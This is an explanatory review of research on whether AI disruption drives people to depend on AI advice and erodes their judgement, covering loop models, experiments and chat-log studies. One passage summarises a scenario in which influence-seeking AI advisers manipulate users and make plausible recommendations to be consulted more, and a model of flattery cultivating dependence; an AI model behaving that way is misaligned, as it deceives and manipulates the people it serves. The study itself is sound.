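# Does AI disruption make people depend on AI advice, and does that erode human judgement?

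## The proposed loop and the terms needed to judge it

An AI adviser is any AI system that a person asks what to think or do about a decision, even if it wasn't built to give advice, such as a general-purpose chatbot asked about a rash, a pension or a failing marriage. Some researchers fear a loop in which AI disrupts work, institutions and relationships, and the people this unsettles turn to AI for advice. They fear that relying on this advice then weakens people's judgement and their ties to those they used to consult, which makes them rely on AI more.

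An invented case illustrates the idea. Denise handles claims for an insurer and loses her job in March when the company automates most of her department. She asks a chatbot whether to look for the same work elsewhere or retrain, and it suggests medical billing. In April she asks it which course to take, and in May whether to pay the fee out of her savings. In June, after paying the fee, she asks how to answer her husband, who thinks the plan is a mistake. By October she has two job offers, and she pastes both into the chat window before she has finished reading the second. She never rings her old manager, who has found work for four of her former colleagues.

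Someone could see this as a story of decline, or as one about a woman with no careers adviser who got free and competent help. She asked the AI five times and followed its advice at least once, but the story contains no evidence on whether she has become worse at deciding without it. Asking for advice, following it and losing the ability to decide without it need separate measurements, and arguments about AI advice often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

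### The two loops, link by link

In the personal loop, one person's reliance on AI reduces her practice at judging, and the lost practice makes her rely on it more. Reliance here means using AI output as a basis for a belief or decision, and it may be entirely justified.

For reliance to reduce practice, Denise would have to do less of the weighing herself than she would have done without the chatbot, such as by comparing fewer courses, making fewer phone calls or spending less time on the second offer. Asking an AI does not always have this effect, since a person who asks for the best objections to her plan may end up deliberating more than before. The lost practice must then reduce her ability, which is called deskilling. The proper evidence for deskilling is that people who relied on the AI perform worse without it than people who kept practising. Finally, Denise must return to the AI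 because of this loss. Rising use is weak evidence of that, because the chatbot may have improved, or unsure people may have been heavy users from the start. A loss of confidence alone could also bring her back. If Denise comes to feel that she is bad at decisions, she will ask again whether or not the feeling is accurate.

In the social loop, which runs through many people at once, disruption caused by AI raises reliance on AI advice, and the effects of that reliance cause further disruption. The loop first requires disruption that AI really caused. The evidence on jobs was mixed in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts. The report cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment,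 and other studies that found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

For the loop to exist, people affected by the disruption must also turn to AI advice more than similar people who were not. Researchers could test this by comparing dismissed workers with workers who kept their jobs at similar firms, measuring how often each group asks AI for advice and how often they follow it.

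For the loop to close, reliance on AI advice must itself cause further disruption. If ten thousand former claims handlers moved into medical billing on a chatbot's advice, wages there could fall and some of them could soon be out of work again. Careers advisers could also lose so many clients that they close, leaving the next person who loses a job with only the chatbot to ask. These effects are collective, so even a careful study that follows individual users will miss them. Detecting them would take data on whole occupations or regions that differ in their use of AI advice.

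Either loop can occur without the other. A person with a secure job can lose the habit of judging, and a labour market can swing erratically as people act on AI advice, even if every jobseeker can still think without help.

### Loop gain

How much a loop matters depends on its gain, which is the share of an initial rise in reliance that returns as further reliance after one trip round the loop. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

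Suppose a shock raises reliance by 100 units. If each unit of added reliance reduces practice by 0.5 units, each unit of lost practice reduces ability by 0.8, and each unit of lost ability raises reliance by 0.5, then practice falls by 50, ability falls by 40, and reliance rises by another 20. The gain is the product of these three effects, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The extra 20 units of reliance lead to 4 more, then 0.8, and so on, until the total increase settles at 125, or 1.25 times the first shock. For any gain *g* between 0 and 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*) times the shock, so a gain of 0.5 doubles it and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1 or more, the total never settles, because each trip around the loop adds at least as much as the one before. Reliance then grows until something else stops it, such as the person having no decisions left to hand over or the adviser making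 a serious mistake.

A loop can therefore exist but have only a small effect, because the links multiply and one weak link is enough to keep the gain low. If only a tenth of lost practice turned into lost ability, the gain in the example would drop from 0.2 to 0.025. A link can also be negative, for example if using the chatbot taught Denise to judge better and she then needed it less. If that made the gain −0.2, the 100 units would fall to about 83.

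A fixed gain is a simplification, and in formal models the strength of the feedback can vary. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a person acts as the AI's message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Messages that cultivate dependence, such as flattering ones, raise ε, but by less as it nears its upper limit. When the cultivation stops, ε decays. The model leaves out a person who uses advice to form a different plan of her own, like a driver who hears "turn left here", infers that there is traffic ahead and picks another road. That is a serious omission for the present question, since a good deal of sensible advice-taking looks like this.

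*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the feedback between delegation and lost capability and finds a threshold. When AI capability passes about 0.85 in the model's units, people shift abruptly from stable autonomy to dependency. The same equations are meant to explain why calculators did no harm and why, according to the paper, reliance on slaves ruined Roman economies. The model also predicts that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability. These mathematical results show that a runaway loop is coherent, but not whether the gain comes near 1 anywhere in real life.

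### Where the idea comes from

Writers on AI risk have discussed most of this under the name "enfeeblement". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term for scenarios in which AI assistance or interference makes humans physically or mentally weaker. Individuals and institutions with impaired judgement then mismanage hazardous technologies, which makes further catastrophes more likely. This is an early version of the social loop, driven by failing judgement. As a precaution, *ARCHES* proposes agreeing on measures of attention span, numeracy, working memory and interpersonal skill, and monitoring them for decline.

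Later catalogues condense the idea into single entries. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists "loss of autonomy and enfeeblement" as a hazard. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, puts delegating key decisions and becoming "cognitively enfeebled" in the same category. This grouping suits a catalogue, but it obscures the question of whether delegating decisions causes the enfeeblement.

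*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risk, describes the personal loop. Grey and Segerie argue that people who let AI handle financial planning, career decisions and relationship advice may lose practical skills and, with them, the ability to recognise inappropriate recommendations. They would then depend on AI more, which would erode their abilities faster. Grey and Segerie think nobody would stop because each act of delegation looks reasonable on its own. The loss of the ability to spot bad advice is the most worrying part of the argument, because people need that ability to judge how much to rely on AI. The main support for the argument is an analogy with satellite navigation and spatial reasoning, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

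*From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) describes a similar cycle in education: students put less effort into reasoning and come to overtrust AI, overtrust weakens their sense of agency, and the resulting anxiety leads them back to AI. Some of these links rest on students' reflections, such as the remark that students under stress slip easily into casual AI use. These reflections show that students recognise the pattern, but they are weaker evidence than a test of what students can do.

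The best-known account of slow human decline relies on a different mechanism. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need human labour, taxes and cooperation. Once AI replaces these, people lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. In this account, politicians rely on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law already is. Citizens face rules that they cannot navigate without AI. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more necessary. This last process is also a loop, but it comes from people never acquiring skills, rather than losing them as in the personal loop.

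The difference affects what counts as evidence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require Denise to become a poorer judge of her own affairs, so proof that heavy users' judgement holds up or declines would not settle whether the argument is right. Another weak point is its assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies as common to them. The assumption has held so far, and the social loop depends on it less than the catastrophe scenarios do, because existing systems could keep disrupting work for years as more firms adopt them.

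Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already described a slow loss of control in his essay *What failure looks like*, where human reasoning becomes weaker "compared to new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error". The weakening is relative, so people can fall behind without reasoning any worse than before. In the essay, investors who try to do some good with their profits end up among automated advisers that manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. AI systems that have come to seek influence also make reasonable-looking policy recommendations so that people will consult them more widely. One cause of rising reliance is therefore the adviser's behaviour, whereas in the personal loop the cause is the user's fading skill. The essay also points out that reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure, and so easier to optimise, than increasing her knowledge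 of the world, which bears directly on people in Denise's position.

### Reliance, delegation and autonomy

Overreliance means relying on AI more than its quality on the question warrants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. A person can have doubts about a chatbot and still take its answer to save time. They also distinguish overreliance from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. Overreliance is easy to recognise when lawyers file a brief that cites six non-existent cases. It is much harder to recognise in life choices, such as Denise's decision about retraining, because there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

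Delegation is a stronger notion than reliance. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines it as adopting an AI-generated recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. For example, a person would be delegating if they pasted a job offer into a chatbot unread and accepted its verdict, but not necessarily if they asked it what medical billing involves.

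Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose ways to tell the two apart. One is to see whether people adopt the AI's recommendation when it conflicts with their prior view, expert advice or an alternative the experimenter offers. Another is to track how much they search, how long they spend on the options, whether they seek second opinions and whether they will justify the decision in their own words. They concede that most existing studies measure willingness or self-reported use, and that these do not yet establish widespread delegation.

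For numerical judgements, psychologists have a simpler measure of how much people follow advice, called the weight of advice. It is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If Denise expects a salary of £30,000, the chatbot suggests £40,000 and she settles on £36,000, the weight is 0.6. The weight doesn't measure whether she was wise to move.

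People sometimes rely too much on a machine's advice and sometimes too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err. Experiments have also found that people follow advice more closely when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, so one cannot assume in advance which error people will make. Aversion can slow the loops, because one visibly bad recommendation may undo months of growing reliance.

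If the loops occur, they threaten autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into competence, authenticity and agency, with competence supporting the other two. Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices.

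An AI adviser can raise one part and lower another. For example, the chatbot may widen Denise's agency by getting her two job offers while she loses competence at comparing them. The personal loop is mainly about competence, and the gradual disempowerment argument is mainly about agency. Philosophers disagree about whether deferring to a reliable adviser reduces autonomy at all. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have no shared definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction and little long-term evidence. They call the idea that individual losses could add up to society-wide effects "highly speculative", which is a fair description of the last link in the social loop.

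### The rival expectation

Cheap, good advice may improve decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, despite their concern, say it can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions, show people options they would not have considered, and help those who cannot find or afford a professional. A person who understands her options better may also become more capable, which would make a link in the personal loop negative.

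In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and people have since had similar worries about the printing press, the calculator and the search engine. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that the feared collapse never came. They reply that AI can replace judgement, whereas a calculator replaced only arithmetic, that companies often design AI products to maximise engagement, and that personalised systems adapt to their users, unlike books. The points about engagement and personalisation apply to particular products, and a different business model could remove them, but the point about judgement would still apply. Even so, Margondai and colleagues describe the evidence for lost capability as "convergent rather than conclusive", and they expect people to relearn a faded skill faster than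 they first learned it.

Ibrahim and colleagues explain when losing a skill is tolerable. Slower mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes are usually minor. They argue that language models are not yet reliable enough across the areas where people use them, and that critical thinking is a foundation for other abilities. The argument about reliability weakens as models improve, but the one about critical thinking still holds because people need judgement to decide when to believe an adviser.

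If the rival expectation is right, people who have used an AI adviser for months should decide at least as well without it as similar people who have not, and should still check its advice against other sources when the stakes are high. Much also depends on what the AI replaces. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect it to supplement professional advice for some users and to replace advice that others could never afford. A person loses a source of advice only if they had a good financial adviser and stopped seeing them.

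## Whether uncertainty and stress make people lean on AI advice

The social loop requires that people unsettled by disruption turn to AI advice more than they otherwise would. Uncertainty and stress might make people rely more on advice from any source, and a chatbot is often the easiest to reach. They might also draw people to AI in particular, even when they could ask another person. Researchers have tested for both effects, mostly in short experiments with small sums of money at stake, and the evidence is weaker than one might expect for such an intuitive idea.

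### The judge-adviser experiment

Many of these experiments share a design. A participant, known as the judge, makes a first estimate alone, such as the weight of a stranger in a photograph. The researchers then show the judge an adviser's estimate, and the judge gives a final answer. These three numbers give the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

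If the judge first says 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70, the weight is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative score, and the measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are identical.

Giving advice a high weight can be good judgement. If the true figure in the example is 72, the judge's first estimate was out by 12 and the adviser's by 8, but the answer halfway between them is out by 2. When the judge and the adviser are about equally well informed, a weight near 0.5 is sensible.

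*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Only information suggesting the quality of the advice independently predicted how much weight people gave it. If the same holds for AI, its reputation for being right may matter more than the circumstances of the person asking.

### Anxiety and advice from other people

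*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) makes the most detailed case that anxiety leads people to lean on advice. It reports eight experiments, and Brooks (2013) included it in her dissertation, *Worry at Work*. In the first experiment, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs and earned a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. They then watched either a mountaineering accident from a feature film or a documentary about fish. Before guessing again, they could choose to see another participant's guesses, and 90% of those who had watched the accident did, compared with 72% of those who had watched the documentary. Among the students who saw this advice, the anxious group gave it an average weight of 0.55 in their second guesses, and the calm group gave it 0.39.

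The researchers argue that anxiety works by lowering confidence. In the fourth experiment, 122 people estimated the money in jars of coins, then wrote about a time when they had felt very anxious or about a typical evening. When they revised their estimates, those who had written about anxiety gave advice a weight of 0.61, compared with 0.36 for the others. Low confidence predicted how much advice people took. Anxiety also slowed them on a test of mental processing, but this slowing did not predict how much advice they took.

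The later experiments are more worrying, because they tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. The researchers told 118 students that their adviser had been accurate either 80% or 50% of the time. Calm students gave the better adviser a weight of 0.34 and the worse one 0.11, while anxious students gave both nearly 0.6. In the last experiment, 139 students learned whether their adviser would earn more if the students guessed too high. Calm students cut the weight from 0.34 to 0.15 when the adviser had this motive. Anxious students again gave about 0.6 either way, although the difference between the two groups' reactions fell just short of statistical significance.

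These results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. In June 2023, Harvard University placed Francesca Gino on leave and requested the retraction of four articles over concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university, according to Many Co-Authors, a project in which six of her collaborators, including Schweitzer, set out to record where the data in her joint papers came from. Brooks and Schweitzer told the project that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of these eight experiments and that they did not know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results, which makes the findings hard to check. The project does not vet such answers, and they are not evidence of a problem with this paper. The chapter also has a minor inconsistency in the third experiment, where it reports lower confidence among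 anxious participants but prints a higher average for them (3.62) than for the calm group (3.00).

The advice supposedly came from other participants, so even if the results are sound, they bear on whether anxiety makes people rely more on advice in general, and only indirectly on whether it makes them rely more on AI.

Anxious people may turn to advice for reasons besides low confidence. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* (2015) starts from the idea that anxious people want emotional support as well as information, and that a benevolent adviser can supply it. If so, a chatbot's warm manner could attract anxious users whether or not its advice is good.

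### Confidence and advice from AI

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan a team retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. For each plan, participants could press a button to get advice that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4. The researchers had deleted one important step from the advice for each event. Participants asked for advice more when they had less confidence in themselves and more confidence in the AI.

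This is the pattern the loop requires, but the study did not cause the participants' uncertainty. Someone who has never organised a camping trip has good reason to feel unsure and to ask for advice, so inexperience could explain both.

The second study, with 300 people, shows more clearly how advice affects confidence, because the researchers chose at random who would receive it. Those who did became more confident in both the AI and themselves. More confidence in the AI should make people more likely to ask it again, while more confidence in themselves should, going by the first study, make them less likely to. It is still unknown which effect is stronger over months of use.

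The added self-confidence was not entirely deserved. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the AI's output thoroughly and missed key information. Someone could therefore feel less dependent on AI while correcting fewer of its mistakes.

### Pressure, stress and fear of rejection

Experiments have found that pressure has mixed effects on how much people rely on AI advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task at which humans do little better than chance. Participants first judged each review on their own, then saw the verdict of an AI that was right half the time, and answered again. In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In a second condition, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and in a third, participants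 had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

Accuracy fell when time was short, but pressure had no simple effect on how much people relied on the AI. When they stood to lose money, participants were somewhat worse at keeping a correct answer when given bad advice. This measure fell by 6% among those who saw no explanation of the AI's verdict and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. The second group also became about 5% worse at using good advice to correct their own mistakes. In Haduong and Smith's statistical models, however, pressure did not significantly predict either measure. They attribute the poor results under time pressure to rushing, since participants spent about 20 seconds on each review instead of 30.

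McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, stressed participants with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure in which people typically give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel. Participants worked on a pattern-learning task with two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, which alternated every ten rounds. Stress affected decisions about whether to rely on the reliable partner, but a cash incentive affected them more. Both had less effect, if any, on decisions about the unreliable partner. Participants took longer to reject advice than to accept it, and those who were both stressed and offered cash made the slowest decisions. They seem to have thought harder before overruling the reliable partner, which does not fit the idea that stressed people accept whatever advice they get.

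*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis, reports that neither time pressure nor the source of advice significantly changed how often adults followed it in an online game about trusting others. The advice came from ChatGPT in half the trials and from another participant in the rest. The hurried trials always came second, so practice could have hidden an effect of time pressure.

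The best evidence that some people lean on AI advice in particular concerns attachment anxiety, a lasting fear of being rejected or abandoned by people one is close to. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI*, measured it in 196 people, who then estimated a stranger's weight with advice from either a human or an AI. The higher their attachment anxiety, the more they relied on the AI's advice, while their reliance on human advice did not change significantly. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted 248 people to feel secure, anxious or avoidant about relationships, and found the same pattern. People who avoid closeness showed no preference for either source.

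Shu and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to anxious people because it offers support without the risk of rejection. If so, disruption that damages relationships would push people towards AI more than disruption that only cuts their income. But asking how heavy a stranger looks carries little risk of rejection, so the explanation needs a test with questions that people would be embarrassed to ask a friend.

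### Asking AI about text that AI wrote

An experiment at the University of Osaka resembles the social loop on a small scale, because AI creates a problem that people can turn to AI to solve. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) gave 87 students 30 Japanese news articles. People had written ten of them, the early language model GPT-2 had generated another ten, and the rest began with human text and ended with GPT-2's. Students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or a fellow student, and answered again. In 2025, they ran sessions with 133 new students, adding advice from linguists and from students in the earlier sessions.

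| Source of advice in Fu and Hanaki's experiments | Average error of the advice, in percentage points | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023–24 | 27.9 | 0.592 |
| Students in the same session, 2023–24 | 28.1 | 0.326 |
| Students from earlier sessions, 2025 | 28.4 | 0.322 |
| Linguists, 2025 | 30.8 | 0.551 |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 27.8 | 0.505 |

Across these sources, the weight students gave to advice matched the source's reputation more closely than its accuracy. In 2025, students gave linguists' advice more weight than ChatGPT's, although the linguists' estimates were slightly worse, perhaps because the linguists weren't paid to be accurate. The students gave advice from other students much less weight than ChatGPT's, although it was almost as good.

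In the 2023–24 sessions, ChatGPT's advice reduced students' errors by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for advice from peers. Fu and Hanaki attribute this difference mainly to the quality of the advice, but the average quality was so similar that the greater weight students gave ChatGPT probably explains a good part of the difference. ChatGPT and the peers were both about as accurate as the students themselves, so it made sense for students to move their estimates roughly halfway toward the advice. Students who saw ChatGPT's estimates came closer to doing that than those who saw their peers' estimates, so their greater reliance on the advice was not overreliance.

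This readiness to move towards ChatGPT's advice did harm when the advice was badly wrong. Students were less likely to benefit from poor advice if it came from ChatGPT than from a peer. Suppose the true figure is 65, a student first says 60, and the advice is 10. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.3, she ends at 45, an error of 20, but a weight of 0.6 takes her to 30, an error of 35. Students moved a smaller share of the way when the advice was far from their own estimate, which gave them some protection.

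Fu and Hanaki expected students to rely on advice more when an article mixed human and AI text, because such articles leave more room for doubt, but the students did not. They may have been unable to tell which articles were mixed, and if so, they would have felt no less certain about them. Reliance also did not grow over the 30 rounds. By 2025 students were using ChatGPT much more often in daily life than the earlier groups had, yet they gave its advice less weight, and frequent users did not rely on it more than others. These results count against the simple idea that using AI makes people rely on it more, although a 90-minute session is a weak test.

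The loop closes only if relying on AI detection causes new disruption. The experiment did not test this, but there are examples in education. Fu and Hanaki cite cases in which detectors wrongly flagged students' work as AI-generated, leading to misconduct proceedings and delayed graduations. They also quote OpenAI on whether such detectors work: "In short, not in our experience." A student who has been falsely accused might well run every later essay through a detector before handing it in. According to research that Fu and Hanaki review, group discussion also improves detection, so people have an alternative to relying on AI.

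### Forces that push people away from AI advice

Algorithm aversion should weaken the link between disruption and dependence on AI advice, but its strength depends on the task. In the research that Fu and Hanaki review, Logg and colleagues found that people favoured advice from an algorithm when they thought an algorithm suited the task ("algorithm appreciation"), and Castelo and colleagues found stronger aversion when a task seemed subjective. Experiments about weights and coins may therefore overstate how readily people would follow AI advice on whether to retrain or leave a marriage.

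Control over the decision also affects how much people rely on an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its answer slightly. Tse and colleagues found that giving people more freedom over the final decision could lead them to rely too heavily on an algorithm that performed badly. A chatbot normally leaves the final decision to the user, which seems to protect her but may also make her less cautious.

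Many people would also rather ask someone who cares about them. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people were far more willing to take financial advice from a romantic partner than from AI, mainly because of the emotional connection. This preference protects people from leaning on AI only while they have a partner to ask. The research also suggests that giving an AI adviser simple human features can make people trust it as much as a partner.

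Disruption can make people angry instead of anxious. In the second experiment by Gino and her colleagues, with 127 students, angry participants were more confident than calm ones and took less advice. The doubts about that paper apply here too, but anger could plausibly have this effect. A worker who blames the AI industry for the loss of her job may refuse to consult its products. None of the experiments here shows how strong such distrust might be, because the researchers supplied the adviser and gave participants no reason to resent its maker.

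Unsolicited advice can also backfire. Fitzsimons and Lehmann, whom Shu and colleagues cite, found in four studies that when unsolicited recommendations contradicted people's first impressions, some people deliberately did the opposite. People could therefore resist AI advice more when they haven't asked for it.

### From minutes in a laboratory to months of upheaval

The anxiety in these experiments usually lasts minutes and has nothing to do with the decision. Brooks and her co-authors deliberately used unrelated anxiety, since a film clip should not affect how someone judges a stranger's weight. Someone who has lost a job, by contrast, is worried about the decisions she has to make, and may never have faced them before. She has good reason to seek more advice, so a rise in requests after mass redundancies would not by itself show overreliance. A decline in people's ability to tell good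 advice from bad would be stronger evidence.

Months of upheaval could have a larger effect than a film clip, since repeated setbacks may wear down a person's confidence. But a longer period also gives people time to consult friends, compare advisers and find out whether earlier advice worked. The laboratory studies mostly lack these opportunities. Haduong and Smith gave no feedback after two practice reviews, and Fu and Hanaki's students saw their results only at the end. People often turn against algorithms after seeing them err, so such experiments may overstate how long people would rely on a poor adviser.

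None of these experiments followed people through a real shock, and there are ethical reasons not to create one. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a British trial with 2,302 participants, studied a single structured conversation rather than use in a crisis, partly for safety. Researchers could still study shocks that happen anyway, such as layoffs. Comparing dismissed workers with those who kept their jobs would be more informative if researchers also tested, before and after the cuts, how well each group tells good AI advice from bad.

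## What records of conversations show about handing judgement to AI

Records of real conversations show what people ask AI when nobody has set them a task, whereas in an experiment the researcher supplies the adviser and usually the question. Most of these records are private and there are too many to read, so researchers use AI models to sort them.

Requests for personal guidance make up a small share of use. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Anthropic counted a conversation as guidance-seeking if the person asked what they themselves should do in their personal life. Denise's question about whether to retrain would count, but a question about what medical billing involves would not. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%,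 met this definition. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Because the 6% is based on roughly one conversation per user, the share of users who ever seek guidance is probably much higher.

### Asking for a verdict or for help in reaching one

A person with two job offers can ask an AI which one to accept or what to consider when comparing them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference in requests to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. In an oracle-style request, the user asks the AI to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording on a subjective personal question. The paper pairs each of four oracle roles with one in which the AI helps but leaves the judging to the user.

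| What the user is doing | Oracle role, with an example | Non-oracle role, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | Interpreter: does this text mean she is upset? | Contextualizer: what are a few ways to read this text? |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: was my manager unfair to criticise me? | Deliberator: what might affect whether the criticism was fair? |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: what should my fitness goals be? | Strategist: how do people go about setting fitness goals? |
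| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: write a text telling her I can't make it | Editor: make my email more concise |

Cheng and colleagues count only explicit requests, which lowers their totals. They leave out a message from someone who tells a chatbot that she feels sad, though she may be hoping for advice. But some requests take the oracle form without handing over much judgement. In the ghost-writer example, the user has already decided not to go and only needs help with the wording. People also ask friends whether they've been unreasonable without intending to accept whatever the friend says. In both public collections of chats they examined, more than 90% of questions about interpretation or about right and wrong took the oracle form, so it may be the normal way to ask such questions.

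An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each message to one of the eight roles or marked it "not applicable". To check the labels, two expert annotators independently sorted 219 messages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.67 with one and 0.71 with the other, compared with 0.67 between the two annotators.

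The model's labels were unreliable for the interpreter role, where one annotator agreed with about 9 of 30 labels and the other with about 14. The model seems to have relied on the topic of the message. For instance, it labelled a question about whether a relationship would improve as a request for interpretation, while both annotators saw a request for evaluation. Many of these errors do not affect the overall count, because interpreter and evaluator are both oracle roles. When the researchers grouped the labels into oracle, non-oracle and not applicable, each annotator agreed with 78% of the model's oracle labels.

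### Whether people ask for more verdicts over time

The best evidence of a trend comes from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. About 30,600 of these were personal questions that fitted one of the eight roles. Cheng and colleagues compared each donor's questions with that donor's earlier ones, and found that the odds of a personal question being oracle-style (a request for a verdict) rose by a factor of 1.40 a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in 50% of personal questions would do so in 58% after one year and 66% after two.

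As a share of all the messages a donor sent, however, oracle-style requests stayed roughly flat. Both results can be true if personal questions become a smaller share of a donor's messages. Suppose a donor sends 1,000 messages a year. In the first year, 250 are personal questions, of which 125 are oracle-style. In the second, 215 are personal questions, of which 125 are again oracle-style. Oracle-style requests have risen from 50% to 58% of her personal questions but are still 12.5% of all her messages.

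The trend is flat partly because donors asked for ghost-writing less over time. When the researchers left out all requests about writing, the odds that a message was oracle-style rose by a factor of 1.30 a year. In the last two years of the data, the odds that a message asked the AI to evaluate something rose by a factor of 1.81 a year for work and 2.00 for relationships, the two largest subjects. Requests for the AI to make a decision showed no significant change in either. These donors were increasingly asking whether they or other people were in the right, which hands over some judgement, but much less than letting a chatbot choose a job would.

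The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified, partly by saying they regularly used Claude or ChatGPT for personal matters, and 52 of those completed the study. People who had tried AI for personal questions and given up could not qualify, and their histories might have shown a decline. The models also improved greatly over the same four years, and Cheng and colleagues say they cannot fully separate changes in users from changes in the models. A rising share of oracle-style questions fits the personal loop, but people may equally have asked for verdicts more often because the verdicts got better.

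Public data give less support for a rise. WildChat is a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. The researchers analysed about 60,000 English prompts from it that had some personal element and were sent between February 2023 and May 2024. The overall oracle share of personal questions did not rise significantly. Requests for interpretation and evaluation rose significantly, but only the increase in interpretation remained significant as a share of all the prompts, and the model often assigned the interpretation label wrongly. WildChat also over-represents heavy users and ends before most of the growth in AI use.

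In ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026 with 1,058 users, people who used AI at least weekly made more oracle-style requests than those who used it less often. When the researchers accounted for other traits, only age and sex remained significant predictors, with younger people and men making more of these requests. Frequent use may therefore have less to do with asking for verdicts than the raw comparison suggests, although a snapshot cannot show how anyone's habits developed.

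### What the donors thought they were doing

Before seeing their results, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. As a group, the donors ranked getting information to make their own judgement as their second most common use, but it was second to last in their chats. They may have interpreted the descriptions differently from how the model applied them when labelling their messages, which would explain some of the gap.

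In written comments, 35 donors expressed surprise at the results. One had not expected 66% of their questions to be what the researchers described to donors as "tell me what to think or do". When the researchers asked for one change they would make, 19 donors said they would make fewer requests of this kind, 7 wanted to use AI more and 6 wanted no change. Nobody checked whether they followed through. People are unlikely to correct a habit they do not notice, so this lack of awareness could strengthen the personal loop. Still, about half of the donors (25) thought they used AI about the right amount, while 23 thought they used it too much.

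### Why people ask AI for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether people ask an AI for verdicts more than they ask a person. They asked 520 Americans to choose a dilemma about work or relationships that resembled one of their own, such as whether to take a job offer, and to discuss it in a chat. About half knew their partner was an AI. The researchers told the others it was another participant, but it was really one of the same AI models playing a human.

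Oracle-style requests made up 20.0% of messages to the partner labelled as an AI and 11.1% of messages to the partner labelled as human. The difference was still significant when the researchers excluded 68 people who had doubted that their partner was human. But people's beliefs about AI may not be the only cause, because the models behaved differently when playing a human and may have invited different questions. The gap remained in participants' second messages, sent after just one reply (16.9% against 7.9%). Even one reply can affect what someone says next, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of people's beliefs from that of the models' behaviour.

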